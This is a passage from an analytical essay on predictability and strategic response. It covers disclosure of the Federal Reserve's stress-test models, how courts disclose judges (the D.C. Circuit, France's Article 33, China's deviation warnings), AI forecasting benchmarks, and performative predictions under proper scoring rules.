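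This is evidence that the banks responded strategically, but they changed their models rather than their balance sheets. American banks can't do that in the Fed's test, because the Fed runs its own models. They would have to change what they own, which is more expensive, and until recently they would have had to guess which changes would help. The European result therefore shows that banks respond to the incentive, but it doesn't show how much an American bank would shift its portfolio once it had the models.

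### When secrecy helps and when it hurts

Secrecy can also do harm, because a bank that cannot predict the test may avoid good investments. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) weigh this harm against the risk of gaming. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its stress-test model. The bank passes if that estimate is above a threshold. If it fails, it must replace the risky asset with the safe one and bear a cost, such as a lower share price.

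If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever it will pass, even if it knows that the asset is dangerous. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider the chance of failing. It buys the asset only if

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c,

where p is its chance of passing, u is its profit if it passes and c is its cost if it fails. The bank knows that a dangerous asset is more likely to fail, so the threat of failure makes it use its own knowledge.

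Suppose a bank is offered one of two risky assets, one sound and one fragile, with equal probability. Either would earn the bank $10 million if it passed the regulator's stress test. The sound asset would benefit society by $6 million, while the fragile one would cost society $12 million because it could do damage in a crisis. The regulator's model passes the sound asset 80% of the time and the fragile one 30%.

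If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys whatever will pass. Society gains ½ × (0.8 × 6 − 0.3 × 12), or $0.6 million on average. If the estimate is secret, the result depends on how much the bank fears failure.

| Bank's cost of failing | What it buys if the estimate is secret | Society's average gain, secret | Society's average gain, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Either asset | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
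| $10 million | Only the sound asset | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| $50 million | Neither | $0 | $0.6 million |

If the cost is $10 million, the bank expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = $6 million from the sound asset and to lose $4 million on the fragile one. Secrecy then works very well, because the bank buys only the sound asset. If the cost is $50 million, the bank expects to lose $2 million even on the sound asset, so it buys neither. Disclosure is better in that case, although it lets some fragile assets through.

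The regulator can also help the frightened bank by making the test easier. Suppose an easier test passes the sound asset 95% of the time and the fragile one 60%. The bank with the $50 million cost now buys the sound asset and still avoids the fragile one. Society gains $2.85 million on average, more than in any row of the table. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that full secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the threshold freely.

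The proof assumes that the regulator can fit the threshold to the bank, which it can't do if it has to use the same threshold for very different banks. The bank with a cost of only $2 million would buy both assets under the easier test, and society would lose $0.75 million on average. Leitner and Williams show that if banks differ enough, full disclosure is better than full secrecy.

That exception could well apply in the United States, where the Fed uses common models and a common formula for 32 banks as different as American Express and Goldman Sachs. But the theory no longer fits the real test exactly, because since 2020 the result has fed into a capital buffer instead of a simple pass or fail. This means c is better understood as the cost of unexpectedly needing more capital. Whether the exception applies depends on that cost for each bank and on how badly the Fed's models misjudge each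 type of asset, and nobody has measured either.

The regulator can also disclose part of its estimate. For example, it might make an announcement only when its model rates an asset very highly. Banks would then treat silence as a warning and buy less, though they would buy too freely after an announcement. The journal version, Leitner and Williams (2023), finds that some disclosure may be best if banks have a large appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little damage.

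From 2019 the Fed disclosed certain equations from its stress-test models and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary of their work on a Duke University blog, Leitner and Williams warn that too many banks might copy those portfolios because they could be surer how the Fed would treat them. Each bank might look safe on its own while all of them depended on the same kinds of loans.

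### The decision to publish the models

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make the test more transparent and its results less volatile. Trade associations for the large banks, including the American Bankers Association, sued the Fed the same month, seeking more information about the test and more say in its rules. In October 2025 the Fed published documentation of the models and asked for comments. It also proposed to consult the public every year on the scenarios and any material change to the models.

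The Fed argued that banks would plan better if they knew how much capital each line of business would require, and that this could help them lend more to households and companies. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" in the test and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that she welcomed the proposal but regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to get the Fed to act.

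Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models understate. He also expected more *window dressing*, temporary changes that make a balance sheet look safer. For example, a bank might buy a hedge that reduces its losses in the test but that it could not realistically maintain in a crisis.

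Barr's other main objection was that the models would "ossify". Banks keep inventing products, and the Fed would have to put each material change to its models through a long public process. He also expected the public comments to be one-sided, since banks would object to anything that raised their requirements and ignore places where the models were too lenient. Over time, this could lower capital even if no bank changed its balance sheet.

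The usual reply to the first objection is that supervisors can watch for gaming. GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, quotes a supervisor who promised to monitor changes in banks' portfolios closely and make sure the banks held enough capital. Monitoring is a reasonable answer to large, obvious shifts. But a supervisor who finds banks crowding into an asset whose risk the model understates will eventually have to correct the model, and that now takes longer. Barr's two objections therefore reinforce each other, because slow revisions give banks more time to exploit an error.

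Publication also makes errors easier to find. Kupiec complained that nobody outside the Fed could check its models, and now academics and investors can. But they have less money at stake than the banks, so the Fed may hear much more about errors that cost banks money than about errors that save them money.

Barr also objected to changes in the models. He calculated that the new models of credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, equivalent to about $115 billion of capital. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on the banking industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to inflate. The American test would then share some of the weakness of the European tests. The $115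 billion measures the effect of milder models on balance sheets that banks had chosen before they saw those models, so it does not include gaming. Barr complained that the Fed had not tried to estimate the effect of gaming, though it acknowledged that gaming would increase.

Some members of Congress also challenged the proposal, according to Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key*. The title's comparison of the Fed's model to an answer key is only partly fair. A pupil learns nothing by copying answers, but a bank that consults the model and sells a truly dangerous loan has done what the stress test is meant to encourage, although disclosure becomes harmful where the model is wrong.

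Barr preferred to raise the minimum requirements and stop using the test to set capital, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. A bank would then have much less reason to predict the test's result. But its requirement would depend more on fixed minimums and risk weights, and Glasserman and Tangirala point out that banks can adapt to any fixed rule, including risk weights.

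### The 2026 test and the final rules

In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave every bank's stress capital buffer unchanged until 2027. Bowman said this would allow the Fed to correct any deficiencies the public found in the models before using them to set new buffers. Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026). He regarded the freeze as the stagnation he had predicted, because banks' requirements would now be based on old assessments of their risks. A pause to collect comments on a new system is weak evidence that the models will stagnate permanently, but it shows that consultation can delay an update.

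The Fed still ran the test. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020. This is not good evidence that banks had begun gaming the test, because the result could not change any bank's buffer and they had little reason to prepare for it. Barr had also described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and he said in February that several changes to the models had made the test easier. The Federal Reserve (2026), however, described the models as largely unchanged from the year before.

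Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Barr again cast the dissenting vote. 鲍, whose Chinese-language article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* gives the fullest account, writes that the rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. The Fed will consult every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This is close to what Glasserman and Tangirala recommended, since a hedge that works against one shock may be useless against the other.

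From 2028, the Fed will also base the buffers of banks that take the test every year on the average of their last two results. It expects the reforms to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone could halve the volatility. Two consecutive averages share one result, so the change between them is half the difference between the other two results, which are two years apart. If a bank's results vary randomly around a stable level, results two years apart typically differ by as much as results one year apart, so averaging halves the typical yearly change.

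Averaging will make the buffer easier to predict, even without seeing the models, because half of the information that determines it will be a year old. But it won't make window dressing less profitable, because a trick that lowers one year's result by one percentage point will lower the buffer by half a point for two years instead of a full point for one.

The trade associations welcomed the rules and said public participation had produced a better test. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considered the test increasingly empty and thought the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements. Like Barr, he would keep it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

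### What would show who was right

Lower buffers after 2027 would not prove that banks are gaming the models, because safer loans, milder scenarios or more lenient models could also lower them. To separate these causes, the Fed could apply one fixed scenario and one fixed set of models to each bank's portfolio before and after publication. Any change in projected losses would then come from changes in the portfolio.

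The Fed would still need to know whether the bank had become safer or had only lowered its projected losses in the published models. It could check with a second set of models that it kept private and did not use to set capital. Suppose a bank's projected loss rate falls from 6% to 5% in the published models. If it also falls by about one point in the private models, the bank has probably reduced its risk. If the private models show no change, the bank has probably moved into assets whose risk the published models underestimate.

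Window dressing would look different in the data, because a bank that only wants to look safe for the test will hold fewer risky assets, or more hedges, on the date when the Fed measures its balance sheet than in the weeks before and after. Some of the smaller banks generally take part only every other year, so they have a reason to dress up their balance sheets in one year and not the next. The 2026 test also had no effect on any bank's buffer, while the 2027 test should. If temporary adjustments appear only in years when the test matters for a bank, they will be hard to explain as ordinary business.

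If secrecy was deterring sound investment, as advocates of transparency argue, banks should lend more where the models turned out to be more lenient than they had feared, and the additional loans should perform about as well as the rest. More lending followed by unusually high defaults would support Barr's view.

Some changes would fit both accounts. Barr predicted that banks would hold less capital above their requirements once the test became routine. But a bank that no longer fears a surprise has a good reason to do so, and supporters of disclosure could call that a success. The record dividends and share buybacks that 鲍 reports after the 2026 test are ambiguous for the same reason, and the frozen buffers may have contributed to them.

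The most direct evidence would come from a real recession. It would not match any of the Fed's scenarios, so researchers would have to enter the actual path of unemployment, house prices and the other variables into the published models and compare the projected losses with actual losses. If Barr is right, the models would underestimate losses most on the assets that banks bought after October 2025.

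## How courts have raised, restricted or used their own predictability

Like the Federal Reserve, courts can choose how much to help outsiders predict their decisions. But a court has no formula to publish, and forecasters who know the facts of a case mostly want to know which judges will decide it and how those judges have ruled before. An appeals court in Washington used to name the judges for a case early, partly in the hope that some parties would settle. France has made it a crime to use judges' names to predict their decisions. Some Chinese courts use software that predicts decisions and warns when a judge's draft differs from the prediction.

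### Early names in Washington

The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, normally hears appeals in panels of three judges. It used to name the panel when it set the date for oral argument, before the parties had written their briefs. No other federal appeals court named its judges so early.

Harry Edwards, then the chief judge, gave the reasons in a 1998 letter quoted in *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, a post on the law blog The Race to the Bottom. The main one was the parties' convenience. But the judges also knew that some parties thought they could predict the result from the names of the judges, and might settle to avoid certain panels. Edwards called this a "false assumption", but said the court was happy to accommodate anyone who settled because of it, since that would reduce its caseload. The judges did not know whether anyone had. If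 Edwards was right, even inaccurate predictions could help the court by leading parties to settle.

In *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, Samuel Jordan (2007) found signs that the D.C. Circuit's policy of naming its panels early was having its intended effect, but concluded that the effect was "far from dramatic". He attributed this to how little litigants learned from the judges' names and how they responded to them. This evidence is weaker than that from Mexico City, where researchers withheld the forecast from randomly chosen suits. The D.C. Circuit applied its policy generally, so there was no comparison group to show how many appeals would have settled anyway.

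There are also theoretical reasons to expect a small effect. Revesz (2000), in *Litigation and Settlement in the Federal Appellate Courts*, showed that naming the panel early discourages some litigation but also creates incentives to litigate. Suppose a company has lost a $200,000 case, and briefing and arguing an appeal would cost $50,000. The company has an 80% chance of winning before a favourable panel and a 20% chance before an unfavourable one, and the two are equally likely. If it doesn't know the panel, its overall chance is 50%, so the appeal is worth $100,000 and the company goes ahead. If it learns early that the panel is unfavourable, the appeal is worth only $40,000, so it doesn't appeal.

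Suppose a second company has a weaker case, with a 40% chance of winning before the favourable panel and 4% before the other. Its appeal is worth $44,000 on average, so it would accept defeat if the court didn't name the judges early. If the court does name them early, the company can file a notice of appeal for a few hundred dollars, wait for the names, and pay for a brief only if it gets the favourable panel. Naming the judges early therefore leads the second company to file appeals it would not otherwise have filed, even though it stops half of the first company's appeals.

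Revesz finds that early naming also makes the court's ideological divisions look smaller than they are. If there were many companies like the first, only the favourable panels would hear their appeals. The reversal rate would rise from 50% to 80% without any judge deciding differently, and nobody would see the unfavourable panels rule the other way.

Naming the judges early, like the forecasts in Mexico City, leads to settlement mainly when it brings the two sides' estimates closer together.

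Some indirect evidence suggests that litigants respond to knowing their judge. In *Trial by Preview*, Huang (2013) studied a rule that makes parties in federal civil cases disclose their evidence to each other shortly before trial. By then they know who the judge is, but not who will sit on any jury. Huang therefore expected the disclosures to affect trials before a judge differently from jury trials. The federal district that includes Los Angeles had opted out of the rule until it became mandatory in December 2000, while the one that includes San Francisco had adopted it years earlier. After the change, verdicts by judges became rarer relative to jury verdicts in the Los Angeles district, but not in the San Francisco one. Huang found a similar pattern in New England.

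This fits the idea that parties use new evidence to predict how a known judge will react, and then settle. But fewer than 5% of federal civil cases reached trial in those years, and Huang had only a few districts to compare. The rule also changed what parties knew about the evidence but did not change when they learned the judge's name.

Huang thinks naming judges early will make settlements depend more on the quirks of individual judges and give an advantage to parties who know the local judges well. But a second post on The Race to the Bottom argues that when judges are named late, only lawyers who often appear in the court or work for large firms can prepare for them. Experienced lawyers probably have an advantage either way, but early naming gives everyone else time to look up the judges' records.

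The D.C. Circuit used to name the panel in the order that sets the argument date, but it stopped doing so from 1 June 2015, according to its *Notice of Final Rules* (2015). It gave no specific reason. The court now posts the judges' names on its website, usually 30 days before argument and never earlier, according to its *Handbook of Practice and Internal Procedures* (2025). Stiglitz cites the court as an example of very early disclosure, but his figure of about two months' notice is out of date.

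Argument normally takes place at least 45 days after the last brief, so the parties have usually paid for their briefs before they learn who the judges are. In the example, most of the $50,000 would already have been spent. The first company would save less by giving up, and the second could no longer wait for the names before deciding whether to pay for a brief. Comparing how many appeals the parties settled or dropped before and after June 2015 would help check Jordan's conclusion, if the mix of cases stayed similar.

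### France's ban on profiling judges

In March 2019 France passed a justice reform that made court decisions available free in electronic form. According to *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, Article 33 of the same law prohibits anyone from reusing the identity data of judges or court registry staff with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices".

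Deputies from the governing party had proposed a ban in almost the same words in an amendment at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Both the amendment and the final law took their penalties from the criminal law on misuse of personal data, with a maximum of five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

The ban is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it still allows companies to forecast what a French court will decide, as long as they don't use the judges' identities. A company may, for example, predict a severance award from a worker's salary and length of service, or compare the awards of the courts in Lyon and Paris. Courts must delete judges' names from published decisions only where disclosure would threaten someone's safety or privacy. In other respects the ban is very broad. It covers analysis of past decisions as well as prediction, applies even if profiling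 is the effect but not the aim, and has no exception for journalists or academics.

The criminal ban went well beyond the recommendations of a group led by the law professor Loïc Cadiet, which the government had asked for advice on publishing court decisions. In its January 2018 report, the group recommended regulating predictive tools through transparency, light public supervision and certification, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

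The group had, however, identified the profiling of judges as a serious danger. According to *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, an account by a developer of the French legal analytics site SupraLegem, the group worried that scores for individual judges could help litigants shop for a favourable court and support campaigns against particular judges. The public might also come to believe that results depended on the judge rather than the law. The developer had told the group that judges' names added nothing to the kind of analysis his site did, but made misuse easier.

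France's Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect, upheld the ban on 21 March 2019. It accepted parliament's aim of preventing profiles of judges that could lead to pressure on them or to litigants choosing courts strategically. It found that the ban neither treated litigants unequally without good reason nor violated their right to a fair procedure.

The concern about trust is the hardest to defend. An honest analysis would reassure people if results don't depend on the judge, and the public has good reason to want to know if they do. Zambrano's work on French custody rulings suggests that judges do differ somewhat, and a ban on comparing them hides such differences without reducing them.

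Lawyers can still form private opinions of the judges they appear before. Those at a firm of two hundred can share what they have learned with each other, while a worker suing for the first time has no equivalent. The ban therefore removes a source of information that could have been available to everyone, while people who can pay for a large firm still benefit from its lawyers' experience.

The worry about pressure is more persuasive. A judge who knows that a website counts how often she rules for asylum seekers might change her decisions to improve the number, or the number might make her the target of a campaign. Raw counts can also mislead, since a judge's rejection rate may be high because her court gives her the weakest claims.

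Assigning judges at random, and later in a case, is a less drastic remedy for forum shopping than the French ban on profiling judges. Huang notes that the Louisiana Supreme Court has urged courts to do this, expressly to stop litigants from shopping for a judge. A party who can't influence the choice of judge can still use a judge's profile to decide whether to settle, but not to get a more favourable one. Litigants could still choose between courts, as they can under the French ban.

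Parliament also considered how to treat judges' names in published decisions. Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), in *Amendement no CL721*, objected that no European country concealed the names of its judges, and that French law guarantees public proceedings. They proposed to leave the names in but forbid their reuse. Their amendment lapsed without a vote, but the final law came close to it. The law lets anyone see who decided a case but forbids collecting many of a judge's cases to find out how that judge usually decides.

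Pseudonyms, which Zambrano used, might be a better compromise. They let researchers measure how much judges differ without telling litigants which judge is which. It is less clear whether the ban permits this, because someone has to use the real names to group the decisions. No prosecution under Article 33 appears to have been reported, so the ban's limits remain uncertain, and there is no good evidence on whether it has reduced forum shopping or pressure on judges.

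### Warnings to judges in China

Chinese courts have treated differences between judges mainly as a problem for management to correct. Their slogan is "similar judgments in similar cases". In 2020 the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when no clear rule applied or when a court's leaders asked for a search. The Supreme People's Court also has a small set of "guiding cases", which are decisions chosen as models. If a judge's search finds one of these, she must normally refer to it when deciding her case. She may choose whether to refer to other similar cases.

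Some courts added software that checks draft judgments. Courts in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China, described a system that learned from past judgments and predicted the result of a new case from its main features. If the judge's draft departed substantially from the prediction, the system issued a warning. The courts said the warning was meant to help court presidents and division heads supervise the judge.

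National guidance does not oblige a judge to accept the prediction. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court said that artificial intelligence must never replace judges in deciding cases and that its output was only for reference. The same guidance encouraged courts to use deviation warnings as a management tool. A judge may therefore be free to keep a draft that differs from the prediction, but a superior may ask her to justify it, while nobody is likely to question a draft that matches.

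A warning can make a prediction come true even if the prediction was not very good. Suppose judges' own views of the right sentence for a certain theft are normally distributed, with a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6 months. The software warns any judge whose draft sentence is more than one standard deviation from the average of last year's sentences. Judges dislike warnings, so any judge whose draft falls outside this range moves it to the nearest edge. Each year the courts recalculate the range from the new sentences.

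| Year of warnings | Range without a warning | Judges whose own view falls outside it | Standard deviation of sentences given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 to 30.0 months | 32% | 4.3 months |
| 2 | 19.7 to 28.3 months | 47% | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 20.6 to 27.4 months | 57% | 2.9 months |

A forecaster who always predicts 24 months seems to improve every year, as her typical error falls from 6 months before the warnings to 2.9 months after three years. But she has learned nothing about the cases. The judges haven't changed their minds either, though by the third year more than half of them are giving a sentence they would not have chosen. The range also keeps narrowing, because the software treats last year's compliance as evidence of what judges think is right.

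If the 24 months were too harsh to begin with, the new data would never show it. Nor would the data show that the software leaves out something important, such as the defendant having stolen to feed her children. A judge who takes that motive into account will look like an outlier, and if the judge changes the sentence because of the warning, the next version of the software will be built on one fewer case showing that the motive matters.

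Real judges might resist more than these do, or respond in less visible ways. A judge who wants to give a light sentence without triggering a warning could describe the theft as less serious in her findings of fact, so that the software predicts a lighter sentence. The records would then show judges agreeing on sentences, even though they disagreed as much as ever about what defendants deserved.

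More uniform judgments would therefore be weak evidence that a system works well, and even the uniformity is hard to establish. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) examined the use of data analysis in Chinese courts and found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. It also cautioned that the tools could diminish judges' authority. The courts' descriptions are good evidence of what officials wanted the warnings to do, but they don't establish how often judges received them, how many drafts changed or whether the changes were improvements.

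The predictability of China's courts has also become harder for outsiders to check. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) found that criminal judgments had been deleted from the country's public database. If unusual or embarrassing cases are more likely to be deleted, the remaining judgments will make the courts look more consistent than they are.

### Managing the data that forecasters use

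Stiglitz proposes that courts adjust their own predictability by controlling the information they release. A forecaster needs data on old cases to train a model, and data on the new case to make a prediction. The date on which a court names a panel affects only the data on the new case. The model can't use what it has learned about a judge until the forecaster knows that she will hear the case.

Changing that date is the easiest of his proposals, because a court can do it administratively and practice already varies widely. The Eighth Circuit names its judges about a month before argument, and many others give one or two weeks' notice. Three wait until the day of argument, including the Fourth Circuit, whose *Oral Argument Calendar* specifies that morning. Courts could also become more predictable by making their case records free and easy for software to read. Neither change would make much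 difference at the Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally sit.

Stiglitz's other proposals would limit the data available to train prediction models. Judges reveal most about themselves when each writes a separate opinion, as in the early Supreme Court, and least when the court issues a single unsigned one. A court could go further and stop publishing dissents, which would hide individual votes, perhaps the most important data for predicting judges in Stiglitz's view. The Court of Justice of the European Union and France's highest administrative court publish no dissents, and Germany's constitutional court published none until 1971. Stiglitz acknowledges that this would be a dramatic step for American courts and that it might change the decisions as well as the forecasts.

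He doesn't want courts to stop explaining their decisions. The Supreme Court now often issues unsigned orders without reasons in emergency cases. Such orders would make the Court harder to predict, but he regards them as outside the normal standards of judging. An unsigned opinion can still give full reasons.

Stiglitz doesn't estimate how much any of these changes would reduce a model's accuracy. He directly measured the value of only one kind of public information, the record of oral argument. He doesn't suggest withholding transcripts, which few people would accept. Unsigned opinions would also take years to have much effect, because models could keep learning from the opinions the sitting judges had already signed.

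A court that hides its judges' votes but names its panels may still reveal a judge's leanings. Suppose one judge always votes to reverse and each of her colleagues does so half the time, independently of the others. A three-judge panel with her on it reverses unless both of the others vote to affirm, so it reverses 75% of the time, compared with 50% for other panels. After a hundred of her cases, the margin of error on her panels' reversal rate would be about eight points, much less than the 25-point gap. Most judges are less extreme and would be harder to identify, but France's parliament evidently thought that names alone could reveal a good deal, since French courts don't publish dissents either.

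When a court hides votes, the public loses much more than forecasts, because dissents show what each judge stands for and whether a decision was close. Dissents can also encourage the challenges to old precedents that Stiglitz fears accurate forecasts will discourage, so suppressing dissents to protect legal change could prevent some of that change. One justice dissented from the 1896 decision that allowed racial segregation, and his opinion gave later lawyers an argument to build on. Without it, a litigant would have had even less reason to think that the precedent might fall.

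Late naming also makes it easier to manipulate a panel, because the parties have no way of knowing if the court replaces a judge before it names the panel. In 1963 a judge on the Fifth Circuit alleged that someone had arranged its panels to secure majorities in favour of civil rights. Brown and Lee (2000), in *Neutral Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, examined the history and concluded that the allegation was probably true. They also found that most federal appeals courts still lacked adequate safeguards.

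The usual defence of naming judges late is that litigants should address the court rather than its individual members. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, which names its judges on the day of argument, told the National Law Journal that lawyers should come prepared "to face the circuit as a whole". It is reasonable to ask this of a lawyer writing a brief, but it doesn't justify concealing a change of judge once the case is over.

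The Race to the Bottom suggests naming the panel before argument and disclosing any changes to it since the court first assigned the case. With that safeguard, naming the panel late is much easier to reconcile with open courts than issuing unsigned opinions or leaving dissents unpublished, because it only delays the information. A litigant may learn who is on the panel too late to settle or redraft her brief, but anyone can still find out later who decided the case and how each judge voted.

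## Why accuracy scores can mislead once forecasts are acted on

Even if a court limits what outsiders learn about its judges, it can't control how good the outsiders' forecasting tools become. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting public events. Their scores came mostly from questions whose outcomes their forecasts could not influence. When a court or agency reacts to forecasts, a forecaster with an equally good score could be useless or even harmful.

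### How good AI forecasters have become

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people with unusually accurate records. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from regularly updated data (for example, whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual), and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). Forecasters don't all answer the same questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty.

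In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Chance could easily explain the remaining gaps (p-values from 0.14 to 0.41), but that doesn't prove the two groups equal. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, by October the best AI systems scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index and the typical superforecaster 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100, so even the leaders have a lot of room to improve.

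The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the institute has to extrapolate, which becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its criticism is fair.

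Some systems also take a shortcut on questions from prediction markets by relying on the market's current price, which the benchmark gives to many systems. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August and found that none had clearly beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters had not clearly beaten it either. A system that matches superforecasters on these questions may therefore be doing little more than matching a price that anyone can look up.

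Newer results from the forecasting site Metaculus also show AI systems forecasting nearly as well as the best people. In the second quarter of 2025, its professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, indistinguishable from zero, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the separate Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place in August and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

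Applicants and officials usually need conditional forecasts, and AI systems have a weaker record on those. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the systems had since improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

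### What changes when people act on the forecast

Forecasts on most leaderboard questions don't affect the outcome, because the people who determine it never see the forecast or have no reason to care about it. A ForecastBench forecast about riots in the Philippines, for example, doesn't influence the rioters. But a system that advises every applicant to an agency, or the officials who decide the applications, may greatly affect the outcomes it forecasts.

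The Brier score shows why this matters. As before, let f be the forecast and R(f) the chance of the event after people have reacted to it. The expected score is then

R(f) × (1 − R(f)) + (f − R(f))².

The first part measures how uncertain the outcome is. It peaks at 0.25 when the event has an even chance and falls to zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. The second part measures how far the forecast is from the true chance.

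On a leaderboard, R(f) is the same whatever the forecaster says. The first part of her expected score is therefore fixed, and she gets the best expected score only by reporting the true chance. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Once the forecast affects the outcome, both parts depend on what she says, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more truthful or useful forecast.

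### When every public forecast is wrong

Suppose a supervisor intervenes in a troubled bank if and only if a public forecast puts its chance of failure above 50%. The bank fails without intervention and survives with it. As in the earlier merger example, any probability the forecaster announces will be wrong.

| Forecast chance of failure | What happens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The bank fails | 0.81 |
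| 50% | The bank fails | 0.25 |
| 51% | The supervisor saves the bank | 0.26 |
| 90% | The supervisor saves the bank | 0.81 |

Even a forecaster who knows everything about the bank and the supervisor can't score better than 0.25, the same score someone who knows nothing gets by always saying 50%. With the best-scoring forecast, the bank also fails. A forecast of a 90% chance of failure saves the bank but scores as badly as a forecast of 10%, which doesn't save it.

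*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) analyses the same problem with a forecast of Covid cases that triggers social distancing. It shows that a correct forecast is possible again if the forecaster gives one probability with the intervention and another without it. In the bank's case, these are 0% and 100% respectively.

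*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that a bank's share price is harder for the supervisor to interpret when investors have already allowed for what the supervisor is likely to do. Suppose the supervisor wants to intervene in any bank worth less than $50 billion, and intervention adds $20 billion to a bank's value. Investors who know what each bank is worth will pay $60 billion for a healthy bank worth $60 billion, but also for a weak bank worth $40 billion, because they expect the supervisor to rescue it. A supervisor who sees only the $60 billion price can't tell whether the bank needs help.

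The supervisor's own information can solve the problem if it is accurate enough. If examiners can estimate a bank's value to within $8 billion, they will put the weak bank between $32 billion and $48 billion and the healthy one between $52 billion and $68 billion. These ranges don't overlap, so an estimate combined with the price identifies the bank. If the examiners can be wrong by $15 billion, an estimate of $50 billion fits both banks. In this example, their error has to be less than $10 billion, or half of what the intervention adds.

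Bond and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A supervisor with precise information can learn the rest from the share price and intervene exactly when he wants to. With moderately precise information, there may also be equilibria in which he misreads the price and intervenes too often. With poor information, no price is consistent with both the bank's condition and the supervisor's response, and Bond and colleagues suggest that trading would break down. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford pointed out a similar problem in 1997 for a central bank that sets policy by following inflation forecasts.

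The argument depends on intervention making the shares more valuable. If the supervisor instead sells a weak bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors, the shares lose value, each price corresponds to only one condition of the bank, and the problem disappears. The argument also assumes that investors know the bank's condition perfectly. Still, American bank supervisors do use market prices, and the model is a reason not to replace their examiners with those prices.

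The same goes for an AI forecaster that relies on market prices. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, largely by consulting market-based trackers. But officials who used such a system to make those decisions would partly be relying on investors' guesses about what the officials would do.

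### Several correct forecasts, with very different results

A forecast can also be correct only because people believed it, when a different forecast would have been just as correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a higher forecast makes a run more likely. With the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues choose for the readers' reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that each would match the probability of a run once it was published.

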